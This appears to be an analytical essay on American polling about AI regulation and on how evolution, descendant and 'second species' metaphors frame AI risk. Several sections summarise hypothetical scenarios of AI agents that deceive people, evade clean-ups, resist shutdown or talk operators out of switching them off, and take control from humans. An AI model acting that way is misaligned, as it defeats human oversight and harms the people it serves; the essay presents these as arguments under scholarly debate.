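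Americans' opinions on some AI issues can change quickly. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, while the regulation figure hardly changed. The rise was about the same among the 1,241 people who took part in both, so it reflects people changing their minds rather than a difference between samples. Data centres started with more people in the middle, since 30% had neither supported nor opposed them in the spring. They are also a local issue, with visible effects on land and electricity. The surveys can't show whether news, campaigning or something else changed people's minds.

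A yes-or-no total also doesn't show how strongly people feel. In the Verasight poll, 36% strongly favoured a pause and 31% somewhat favoured it. If a comparison moved a third of those who somewhat favoured a pause to strongly favouring it, total support would stay at 67%, but strong support would rise by about ten points. Experimenters can detect this change only if they offer a scale of answers and report more than the total.

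#### Support without priority

Strength of feeling matters because politicians have limited time and voters have one vote for every issue. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In October 2026, 21% picked AI, about as many as picked crime or taxes. Inflation and the cost of living was picked by 61%, jobs and the economy by 44%, and health care by 41%.

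About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation, but only about one in five put AI among their top concerns. A politician who blocks a popular AI law may therefore lose few votes over it, particularly if the opposing party has no clear reputation on AI. In the September poll that Labow describes, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who chose a party were almost evenly divided.

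The priority people give AI has also changed more than their support for regulating it. AI was a top-five issue for 7% of people in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Over the same ten months, the share wanting more regulation rose by six points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that the autumn increase came while leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. News is therefore a likely cause.

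A comparison could matter politically by making people care more about a policy they already favour. "AI is a new species" might not persuade anyone new to support a pause, but it could make an existing supporter think about AI when deciding how to vote. An experiment that measures only support for a pause would show no effect. To detect the change, researchers would have to ask people to rank AI against other issues, as Navigator Research did, or give them the chance to act, such as by writing to a representative.

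### How much the wording of a question changes the answer

The wording of a poll question can affect the result even without a metaphor. YouGov asked about a pause in three versions, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and another of which included a short statement of the opposing view. According to Rethink Priorities, support for a pause ranged from 58% to 61% across the three versions and was 60% in the one with the opposing view.

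Rethink Priorities tried to make its own question more neutral by saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and adding that others disagreed. It surveyed 2,444 people online and weighted their answers to match the adult population. It found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Rethink Priorities suggested that the neutral wording might explain why its figure was lower than YouGov's. It may explain some of the gap, but the two organizations also recruited people differently, and a quarter of Rethink Priorities' respondents took no side. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll and 74% did in the YouGov version that included an opposing view, which narrows the gap from nine points to seven.

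Polls on regulating AI can produce quite different results even when the wording is nearly the same. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and estimated that 70% were in favour. This 15-point difference is larger than the difference between the two organizations' pause questions. Differences in sample, method, answer options or timing can evidently affect results as much as rewording the question.

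The FDA questions also contain an analogy, since they compare AI models to new drugs. The Future of Life Institute likewise asked about regulation "like pharmaceuticals". Neither poll included a control question without the comparison, so the effect of the comparison is unknown. A Harris and MITRE poll in November 2022 found 82% in favour of government regulation in general, but that proposal is vaguer than a new agency and probably easier to accept. Published polls are therefore an imperfect baseline for an experiment on analogies, because some already include an analogy in the question.

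How AI is described may influence people's answers more than the details of a policy. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of people expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities later estimated 48%. It noted that Monmouth's phrase could make people imagine a hostile machine, which is close to the effect a species or rivalry metaphor is meant to have. But Rethink Priorities also offered more gradations of good and harm, which probably drew people away from the middle. In the Monmouth poll 46% expected equal amounts of both, compared with 19% in the later one. The difference in expected harm was much smaller, with 41% in the Monmouth poll and 31% in the later one expecting more harm than good.

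The YouGov results are the best guide to what a metaphor might do, because the pollster and the policy stayed the same. Support varied by only three points, even though mentioning a thousand prominent signatories, or the case against them, changes the information people have. A metaphor that adds no information is unlikely to have a larger effect, which is consistent with the estimate of about two points from experiments on other subjects.

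The effects may be this small because people have settled views about AI that a sentence can't easily change. Or people may be answering from a general feeling that AI should slow down, without thinking much about the particular pause. Rethink Priorities was worried about the second possibility and warned that its questions might be measuring "pseudo-opinions".

Some evidence suggests that people don't answer at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared the same people's answers four months apart. Their expectations of AI's impact had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean no relationship. Their reports of how often they used AI were only slightly more stable, at 0.66. But a general feeling about AI can be just as stable in people who have no considered opinion on how long a pause should last. For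 them, a metaphor might do little to change support in a survey, while a concrete description of a pause's drawbacks could change it a good deal.

### The comparisons people volunteer

People also have their own comparisons for AI before an experiment begins. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___." About a thousand people took part each month from May 2023 to August 2024, except for four months missed because of technical problems. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that resembled ChatGPT's. About 11,790 answers remained.

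To sort the answers, the researchers first deleted words such as "AI" that nearly everyone had used. A language model then converted each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters. The researchers discussed these clusters and merged the ones that seemed to express the same idea. For example, they put "a chef combining ingredients" and "stringing together ideas" under the label "synthesizer". This produced 20 "dominant metaphors". After the researchers added leftover answers that were close enough to one of these, the 20 metaphors covered about 90% of all the answers.

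The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Comparisons to libraries, genies, mirrors and children were less common. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

#### Where the species, the rival and evolution appear

None of the 20 categories is a new species, a rival to humanity, evolution or a race between nations. The closest to a species are "lifeform" and "animal", with 2% each and 439 answers in total. Neither clearly changed in frequency over time. The published examples are mostly gentle. One person compared AI to a plant that uses whatever its environment provides, and others thought of training a dog. One participant's answer, "a tame wolf", is closer to the warning in the species comparison, because they added that it could be dangerous.

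Images of conflict appear in two other categories. "Robot" includes references to the Terminator alongside harmless remarks about robots that try to think. "Thief" includes the complaint that companies created AI to steal jobs, which presents AI as a rival for work more than for control of the planet. The word "evolution" appears in one published example under "computer", where a participant called AI a computerized evolution of the human mind. The participant seems to have meant an improved version of the mind, not competition or natural selection.

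The rarity of these images doesn't show that people reject them. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI *works*, so people were likely to describe mechanisms, such as looking things up or combining ingredients. Even someone who thinks about a race with China every day would probably not mention it in reply. The categories also depend on how the researchers merged the clusters, and a few answers about species could be in "lifeform" or among the 10% that fit no category. The dataset is public, so anyone could check by searching for "species".

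People produce different images when they talk about AI's dangers. In an Associated Press story about its September 2026 poll, carried by the Los Angeles Times, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch was mainly worried about losing his job. But he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said of AI, "It's going to evolve". He is only one person, but his answer suggests that a rivalry or evolution metaphor would remind some people of an idea they already have, and so would add less for them than for people new to the idea.

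#### Warmer images, and what the scores measure

Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. They counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model that fills in missing words gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" in a sentence such as "___ is a teacher". They scored warmth and competence by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

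The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Average warmth rose by 41%, and competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants, children, gods and robots became more common, while those to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers became less common. Every category except "thief" was warm on average.

Some individual answers get odd scores. Among the published examples, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" count as warm, while "a forever friend" counts as cold. Errors like these may cancel out across thousands of answers, but a program that gives friendly words high scores could also score sarcastic or uneasy answers as warm.

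Even so, many of the plain answers are friendly, and people gave them when most Americans in the AIMS survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Someone can find today's chatbot as helpful as a librarian and still not want a company to build something far more capable, so campaigners who assume that friendly images must weaken support for restrictions could easily be wrong.

#### Metaphors, trust and cause

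After giving their metaphors, participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Participants' choice among the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added 6% more. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower.

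People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of trust. Cheng and colleagues say that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" trust and adoption, but that wording is too strong because about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained. They did not ask about regulation, a pause or a ban, and trust is a poor proxy for support for those policies.

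Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show cause and effect. As with "new species", the attitude may come before the phrase, or both may come from one experience, such as an artist's belief that a company copied her paintings. Everyone also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "AI is like a thief" could have lowered the trust people reported a minute later. Asking a random half of the participants about trust first would have shown whether this happened.

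Differences between groups also suggest that the image alone doesn't determine the attitude. Women and non-binary people compared AI to a genie more often than men did, and women trusted AI less than men. Non-white participants also made this comparison more often than white participants did, but they trusted AI more.

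## What does describing AI development as evolution show, and what does it hide?

Evolution was not among the common comparisons that Americans volunteered, but writers on AI use the word to make three different claims. Some mean that companies and customers select among AI systems roughly as nature selects among animals. Others mean that training a model resembles the process that produced human beings and can go wrong in the same way. A third group means that AI systems will be humanity's descendants. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and they lead to different policies, so saying that AI "is evolving" doesn't by itself favor a particular policy.

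### Selection among AI systems

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None requires DNA. Web browsers meet all three conditions, an example Dan Hendrycks gives in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Internet Explorer lost its users, Chrome gained them, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

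AI systems meet the conditions too. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new models by copying or learning from old ones, and customers adopt some and drop others. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, adds that competition may become the main influence on which AI systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

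He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, bears an infected ant no malice, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host.

His argument about AI is roughly that companies and armies hand decisions to AI agents because agents are cheaper and faster than staff, and overseers stop checking after months without a mistake. If one company tells its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it earns more on average and other companies copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off also last longer. Eventually the most common agents deceive people, gather resources and resist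 shutdown, although nobody asked for this. One careful developer can't prevent it, because its agents lose customers to those of less careful competitors.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves, and their developers often can't explain what they do. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it isn't evidence that customers prefer selfish systems, which is the step the argument most depends on.

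Hendrycks uses evolution to argue for regulation rather than for adapting to the process. He compares the process to a market that needs oversight. He wants developers to design agents' motivations carefully and constrain their actions, and he wants institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop the competitive struggle altogether.

#### The case of the friendly dog

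In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI systems must therefore become selfish. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. But breeders have usually kept the gentle dogs and killed or sterilized those that attacked people, so most dogs are docile.

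Biologists usually distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones by who controls their reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and then a narrow one, which covers only blind selection, to predict what AI will be like. Hendrycks mentions the distinction in an appendix but sets it aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, although it matters a great deal for predicting whether an animal will be aggressive.

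They also list ways AI development is an unusual case of evolution. Animals inherit their traits mainly from their parents, but AI companies borrow from rivals. Mutations are mostly small and random, while engineers make large changes on purpose and have some idea of what the changes will do.

Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the results depend on what the breeders want.

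Boudry and Friederich argue that companies competing for customers have reason to breed safe AI. They point to aviation and nuclear power, two dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the costs that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which had exposed its poor security. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, extends it to rivalry between states, since no government wants a weapon that ignores its orders.

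The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks because airline passengers risk their own lives, while a company that buys an AI agent willing to break the law may keep the profit while strangers bear the harm. Such a buyer's preferences give the seller less reason to be careful. Boudry and Friederich credit some of the improvement in aviation safety to national and international regulation. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. Their objection undermines the claim that competition naturally produces selfish AI, but it doesn't show that laws are unnecessary.

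### Who sets the criterion

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use will break the law when they can get away with it, and that these agents spread 10% faster than the rest in each round of buying and copying. The ratio of lawbreaking agents to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. It reaches 1 to 1 when

1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

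The lawbreaking agents therefore make up half the population after about 48 rounds. Their share grows slowly at first and is only 9% after 24 rounds, so an observer could easily dismiss them until then.

If buyers insist on audits, or a regulator imposes fines large enough to cancel the advantage, the lawbreaking agents remain at 1% of the population however many rounds pass. If heavier fines make them spread 10% slower than the rest, their share falls below one in ten thousand by round 48. The population still evolves, but towards agents that obey the law.

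Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population, to extend Darwin's logic beyond biology. If copying is perfect, it reduces here to

change in share per round = s × p(1 − p) ÷ (1 + s × p),

where p is the current share of lawbreaking agents and s is their advantage. With p at 0.01 and s at 0.1, the share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in the first round. Nothing in the formula records where s comes from. It could come from a predator, a customer, a test that engineers designed or a fine that a parliament voted for, and the curve would look the same.

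The word "evolution" can hide who could have acted differently. "The lawbreaking agents evolved" and "companies bought the lawbreaking agents because nobody punished them for it" can describe the same 48 rounds, but only the second sentence identifies anyone who had a choice. The evolutionary description draws attention to competition and to results that no single company intended, and away from developers' decisions and the power of law. Readers who notice the competition may want rules that bind every company at once, as Hendrycks does, but they may conclude that rules are useless if they hear only that the fittest survive.

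The description does show the effect of delay, which a list of companies' decisions would not. If the regulator waits until round 48 to cancel the lawbreaking agents' advantage, they stay at half the population. Getting them back to 1% would take a 10% disadvantage lasting about 44 more rounds. The urgency depends on how long a round lasts. The first 48 rounds take 24 years if each is a six-month generation of models, but about seven weeks if agents copy other agents daily. Hendrycks expects that AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

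### When nobody does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and blind selection could make them as selfish as wild animals. So the dispute is partly about how close AI systems are to copying themselves in this way.

Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, think the comparison between AI development and evolution is close. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. One of its ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra has produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, that nobody designed.

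They object to the dog comparison because breeders selected for traits such as fur and milk, which don't affect whether people stay in charge. AI developers select for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They add that many people now do the selecting, because once a company publishes a model's parameters, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can all modify it. A model that its maker selected for docility may later reach users who prefer one that evades filters.

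Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that breeding doesn't require coordination, since thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without it. Quillette published a magazine version of the reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry argues that a criminal who wants a model for fraud is also selecting for something he values, and that the harm comes from his intentions. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

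The point about criminals is sound, but the chess example is much less convincing. A chess program can't act outside the game, and Boudry himself writes, in a paper with Friederich, that such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They also report a wide expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do know these things. Such a system might behave well only while people are selecting. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so natural selection can't be what made it selfish. That answer defends their argument about evolution, but it doesn't address selfishness that arises in some other way, which they leave outside the paper's scope.

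Müller and colleagues also compare attempts to control AI to antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. By a calculation like the earlier one, if a clean-up deletes 10% of ordinary self-copying programs in each round but misses the evasive ones, the evasive ones gain an advantage of about 11% per round. The clean-up therefore raises their share from 1% to half in about 44 rounds. Boudry accepts this mechanism but expects an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

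The two sides nearly agree on policy. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents outright. They disagree about whether current research is heading towards the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce offspring. Boudry answers that "better" means scoring well on coding tests that people chose. He is right about that system, and "who chose the test?" is a good question to ask of any claim that AI is evolving.

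### Training as evolution

The second claim is about what happens inside a single model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, make it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring, but people evolved a liking for sex, sweet food, company and status rather than a single-minded wish for offspring. Those likings tended to lead to offspring in the conditions of the time. People then invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

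Training also rewards results. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have improved the output. After a huge number of repetitions, the model scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever drives the model may be only loosely connected to the score, as human desires are to reproduction. This mismatch may not appear until the model has new options, and a very capable model would have many. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

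In Gentner's terms, the analogy maps reproduction to the training score, genes to the model's internal numbers, and contraception to some future behaviour that nobody wants. Its conclusion depends on a causal relation, that selecting for a result doesn't make that result a goal. The objection that computers don't reproduce sexually therefore doesn't answer the argument, because it doesn't address that relation.

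Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that training an AI model should be compared to a person's learning rather than to the evolution of the species. Evolution changed genes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person then learned most of their values over a lifetime, during which evolution couldn't correct them. Training, by contrast, changes the model's internal numbers directly and repeatedly, in response to behaviour that developers can observe.

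He also objects that the contraception example doesn't show a mind formed in one environment misbehaving in another. People who use contraception grew up in the modern world and learned their preferences there, so they are the product of a different "training run" from prehistoric people. On this view, the gap between ancient and modern behaviour is little evidence of what a model will do when it is deployed.

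Pope's objections considerably weaken the analogy as a source of predictions. Human evolution is a single case, and it differs from training at the step that matters. The more modest claim, that a high score doesn't guarantee a system has learned the intended goal, still holds because it doesn't depend on evolution. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. In Hendrycks's more everyday example, people who reward a chatbot for answers they believe are true also reward it for repeating their mistakes.

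The analogy draws attention to unintended results and vividly explains why a model's good behaviour doesn't prove that it has good goals. It suggests testing models before release or, for those who think no test would be good enough, halting development. But it hides the developer. Natural selection had no engineer who could notice humans using contraception, then go back and change the training. An AI company has many engineers who can make such changes, and managers who decide whether to release the model anyway. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, "the behaviour evolved" sounds like an accident of nature, while "the company trained it, tested it and sold it" raises the question of liability.

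### Succession: AI systems as descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to work in AI research, argues for the third claim in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a Quillette essay written after the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in that person codes for behaviour, in them or in their descendants. For thousands of years, he says, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law, democracy and other parts of human culture, and the systems will pass these on when they help to build their successors. He argues that AI systems are therefore "literally our descendants". Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even strange ones, so he considers fighting AI an evolutionary mistake.

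Hanson supports this with an analogy to someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth because space is much larger and its inhabitants might one day dominate those who stayed behind. Before anyone has left, he says, the inhabitants of space are future descendants, not a rival group. He sees AI systems the same way, as descendants who spread out through the space of possible minds. He opposes strong regulation and wants people to let these descendants choose what they become.

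The most serious difficulty is getting from what natural selection favours to what people should do. Most people who use contraception don't think they are making a mistake, even though they leave fewer descendants than they could. If people may ignore natural selection when planning a family, they may presumably ignore it when writing an AI law. Someone who cares about distant descendants can also object to a change that harms the children alive today, who are descendants too.

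Hanson's conclusion also depends on AI systems inheriting human values. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also compare AI development to evolution, deny that this happens. If training passes on only habits that scored well, the resulting systems might be able to discuss friendship without valuing it, and "descendant" would describe little more than their origin.

Others see the succession of humans by AI as a reason for optimism or haste. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thinks humans won't remain "the crown of creation" and finds this acceptable because the universe is moving towards greater complexity. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who described Google's co-founder Larry Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, makes a similar argument from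 physics rather than biology. Its founders claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilizations that capture more energy, that people should help this along, and that intelligence doesn't have to remain biological. Hanson asks governments not to restrain AI, while the accelerationists want everyone to speed up its development.

Boudry and Friederich trace this idea back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would rule the world. They consider many such predictions outdated because the predictions assume that evolution progresses towards perfection, when it produced the liver fluke as well as the human brain. Hendrycks adds that unrestrained selection would be bad for AI systems too, since it could trap them in permanent conflict. He also answers accelerationists, who argue on a cosmic scale, that a future civilization might at worst lose a few galaxies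 per year to slower development, which is negligible compared with the risk of losing everything by rushing.

Calling the succession inevitable is also in tension with opposing a moratorium. If nothing could stop AI from replacing people, a moratorium would fail and there would be no need to oppose it. People who campaign against one evidently think a law could make a difference.

Calling AI a "descendant" emphasizes continuity and the pride and duty that parents feel. It draws attention away from the people who would have to give something up, and from companies' choice to build these systems. The comparison to a child also leaves out that companies own these systems and charge people to use them.

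### What experiments have measured

No known experiment isolates the effect of evolutionary language, or of the claim that AI progress is inevitable, on support for AI policy. Two studies come fairly close.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested wording meant to make people notice the humans behind AI, which is nearly the opposite of describing AI development as evolution. One text explained that people choose and clean the data, design and test the system, and interpret its results. Readers of this explanation were less likely to believe that AI doesn't need humans to function.

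According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, 7,867 American adults took part in three online survey experiments, the last of which ended in March 2023. Those who read a message had to keep it on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and a control group read nothing. Because no group read the same facts in literal language, the experiments can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the facts. Someone can also believe that AI needs humans without supporting a law about it.

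The institute's focus groups suggest that the effect of evolutionary language may be hard to predict. Some participants had expected AI to "take over". When they read that AI finds patterns in data and has no human-like awareness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about how people could control it. Only 36 people took part, and the institute wanted to turn attention from existential fears to bias. But if such a text makes people calmer and less fatalistic, a text about evolution could make them more afraid and more fatalistic. Fear would tend to raise support for a pause and fatalism to lower it, so average support might hardly change.

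The second study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, measured policy opinions but used different language. It was an experiment within a nationally representative online survey that asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a "social progress" frame supported AI more than people who read a "Pandora's box" frame. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing machines from films had no effect by themselves, though they changed the texts' effects.

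This shows that a description of AI can affect support for funding or banning it. It doesn't show that talk of inevitable progress does so, because a promise of social progress presents AI as good for people, not as unstoppable. Arguably, only the Pandora's box frame suggests something irreversible. The reported difference is also between two opposed messages, as in the original crime experiments, with no plain wording for comparison.

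A direct test would need a literal control for each claim. The sentences below are illustrations, and all of the predictions are untested.

| Claim | With the comparison | Literal control | Untested prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | AI systems are evolving, and only the fittest survive. | Companies copy the AI systems that sell best and drop the others. | More worry, but less support for regulation than the control, which names someone a law could bind |
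| Training | Evolution shaped us to reproduce, and we invented contraception. AI may surprise its makers in the same way. | An AI system can score well in training and still learn a goal its makers didn't intend. | Slightly more support for safety tests or a pause |
| Succession | AI systems are our children and the next step in evolution. | AI systems learn from human culture and may take over much of what people do. | Less support for a ban among people who already like AI, and more among those whom the idea alarms |
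| Inevitability | AI progress is a force of nature that nobody can stop. | Companies will probably keep improving AI quickly. | Less belief that a pause would work, with little change in worry |

To test whether describing AI development as evolution makes it seem inevitable, a survey would have to ask separately whether the government *should* slow AI development and whether it *could*. Someone who answers "no" to a single question about supporting a pause may think a pause would be harmful, or may want one but believe it is impossible. If the description has the effect its critics fear, it would change answers about whether the government could slow development more than answers about whether it should.

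## What does comparing AI to another species show and hide, and does it persuade?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people do with the forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that humanity could end up in the same position. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks whether people can stay in charge of their own future once there are machines far more intelligent than they are, and he calls this "the gorilla problem". Unlike evolutionary comparisons, which are about how AI systems come to have their traits, Russell's is about the balance of power between people and the finished systems, whatever process produced them.

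### The argument, premise by premise

Russell's comparison is one version of what AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* calls the second species argument. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, and Katja Grace wrote the list in 2024 with Nathan Young and Josh Hart. They break the argument into four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better.
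2. If another "species" appears that does both better than humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be that species.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

Their illustration is an orangutan that uses a stick to get at some juice, while people use tools, buildings and teamwork to control the orangutan. The reader has to decide whether a sensible orangutan would have chosen to invent humans. This gives the imaginary orangutan a decision to make, as an AI company or a parliament has. The gorilla version includes no such decision, because the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human lineage by accident about ten million years ago. Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School draws the same contrast in the Taipei Times, warning that people could create a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design".

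In the notation used earlier for Gentner's theory, the listener starts with

CAUSE { MORE-ABLE(humans, gorillas), CONTROL(humans, gorillas) }

and substitutes to get

CAUSE { MORE-ABLE(AI, humans), CONTROL(AI, humans) }.

In this analogy, humans are the powerful species relative to gorillas but the weaker one relative to AI, so people are meant to see themselves in the gorilla's position.

The four steps don't establish that AI would harm anyone. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (the "x" stands for "existential") gives a stronger conclusion, that humans will lose control over the future and that the future will lose most of its value. To reach it, a person also has to believe that the new species would want things that are bad for people. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom the page quotes, includes this condition when he says that humanity might become only the second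 most powerful "species" on Earth if AI systems don't want to obey.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He calls it "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump, a short story that prompts a judgement.

### Does greater ability lead to control?

Among animals in general, greater intelligence doesn't bring control over other species. Grace and her co-authors point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't taken over from them in any sense. A defender can reply that intelligence brings control only above some threshold. In Campanella's account, Russell thinks humans crossed one, after which no other primate could compete with them. That is plausible, but humans are the only species known to have crossed it, so the second premise, that greater intelligence brings control, generalizes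 from a single case.

Culture may also explain human dominance better than individual intelligence does. One person alone in a forest has little power over a gorilla. People gained their power by storing knowledge, teaching it and working in large groups. If that is the cause, intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI system dominate anyone. This objection helps the critics only partly, because AI systems learn from the written record of human culture, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and let them exchange messages. The objection mainly changes which abilities to worry about. A system that can plan, persuade and coordinate might gain control over people in a way that a calculator, however good at arithmetic, does not.

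Critics also point out that powerful countries have rarely wiped out weaker ones, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is a good reason to distinguish loss of control from extinction. But foreign rule lasted for generations in many colonies and a great many people died under it, so the history is less reassuring about loss of control itself. Colonial powers also depended on the labour of the people they ruled, whereas an AI system that could do all the work itself would not have that reason to keep people alive.

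### People build AI and can decline to

The most important difference is that gorillas didn't make humans. Gorillas couldn't examine early humans' brains, test how they behaved, retrain them or decide not to release them. AI companies can do all of this with their models, although they can't yet examine a model's workings very well.

Defenders usually reply with an argument about the off switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees or Neanderthals didn't switch humanity off, since they had reasons to. He answers that humans could anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be better at this. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks such a system would talk its operators out of switching it off. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he compared people to three-year-olds trying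 to control adults, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

Bostrom and Hinton describe a system that already exists and resists. Their replies don't apply to a company's earlier decision about whether to train it. To show that companies will train it anyway, a defender needs a different argument, such as that each company expects a competitor to build the system if it doesn't.

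The fact that people build AI therefore weakens the prediction that AI will dominate humans, but it strengthens the case for a law. A government can regulate a few companies with large data centres, whereas nobody could have regulated the arrival of humans on the gorillas' behalf. Campaigners who use the gorilla comparison to argue for a pause are relying on this difference, and it would help their case to mention it.

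Few members of the public seem to object, unprompted, that humans would control AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. Only 8.8% said AI would be under human control, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

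### Would AI want what people have?

People threaten gorillas mainly by clearing their forests and hunting them. An AI system doesn't need food, and it's not obvious what else it would take from people. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, once wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, which for him was to be the dominant species. The comparison assumes that AI systems would want this.

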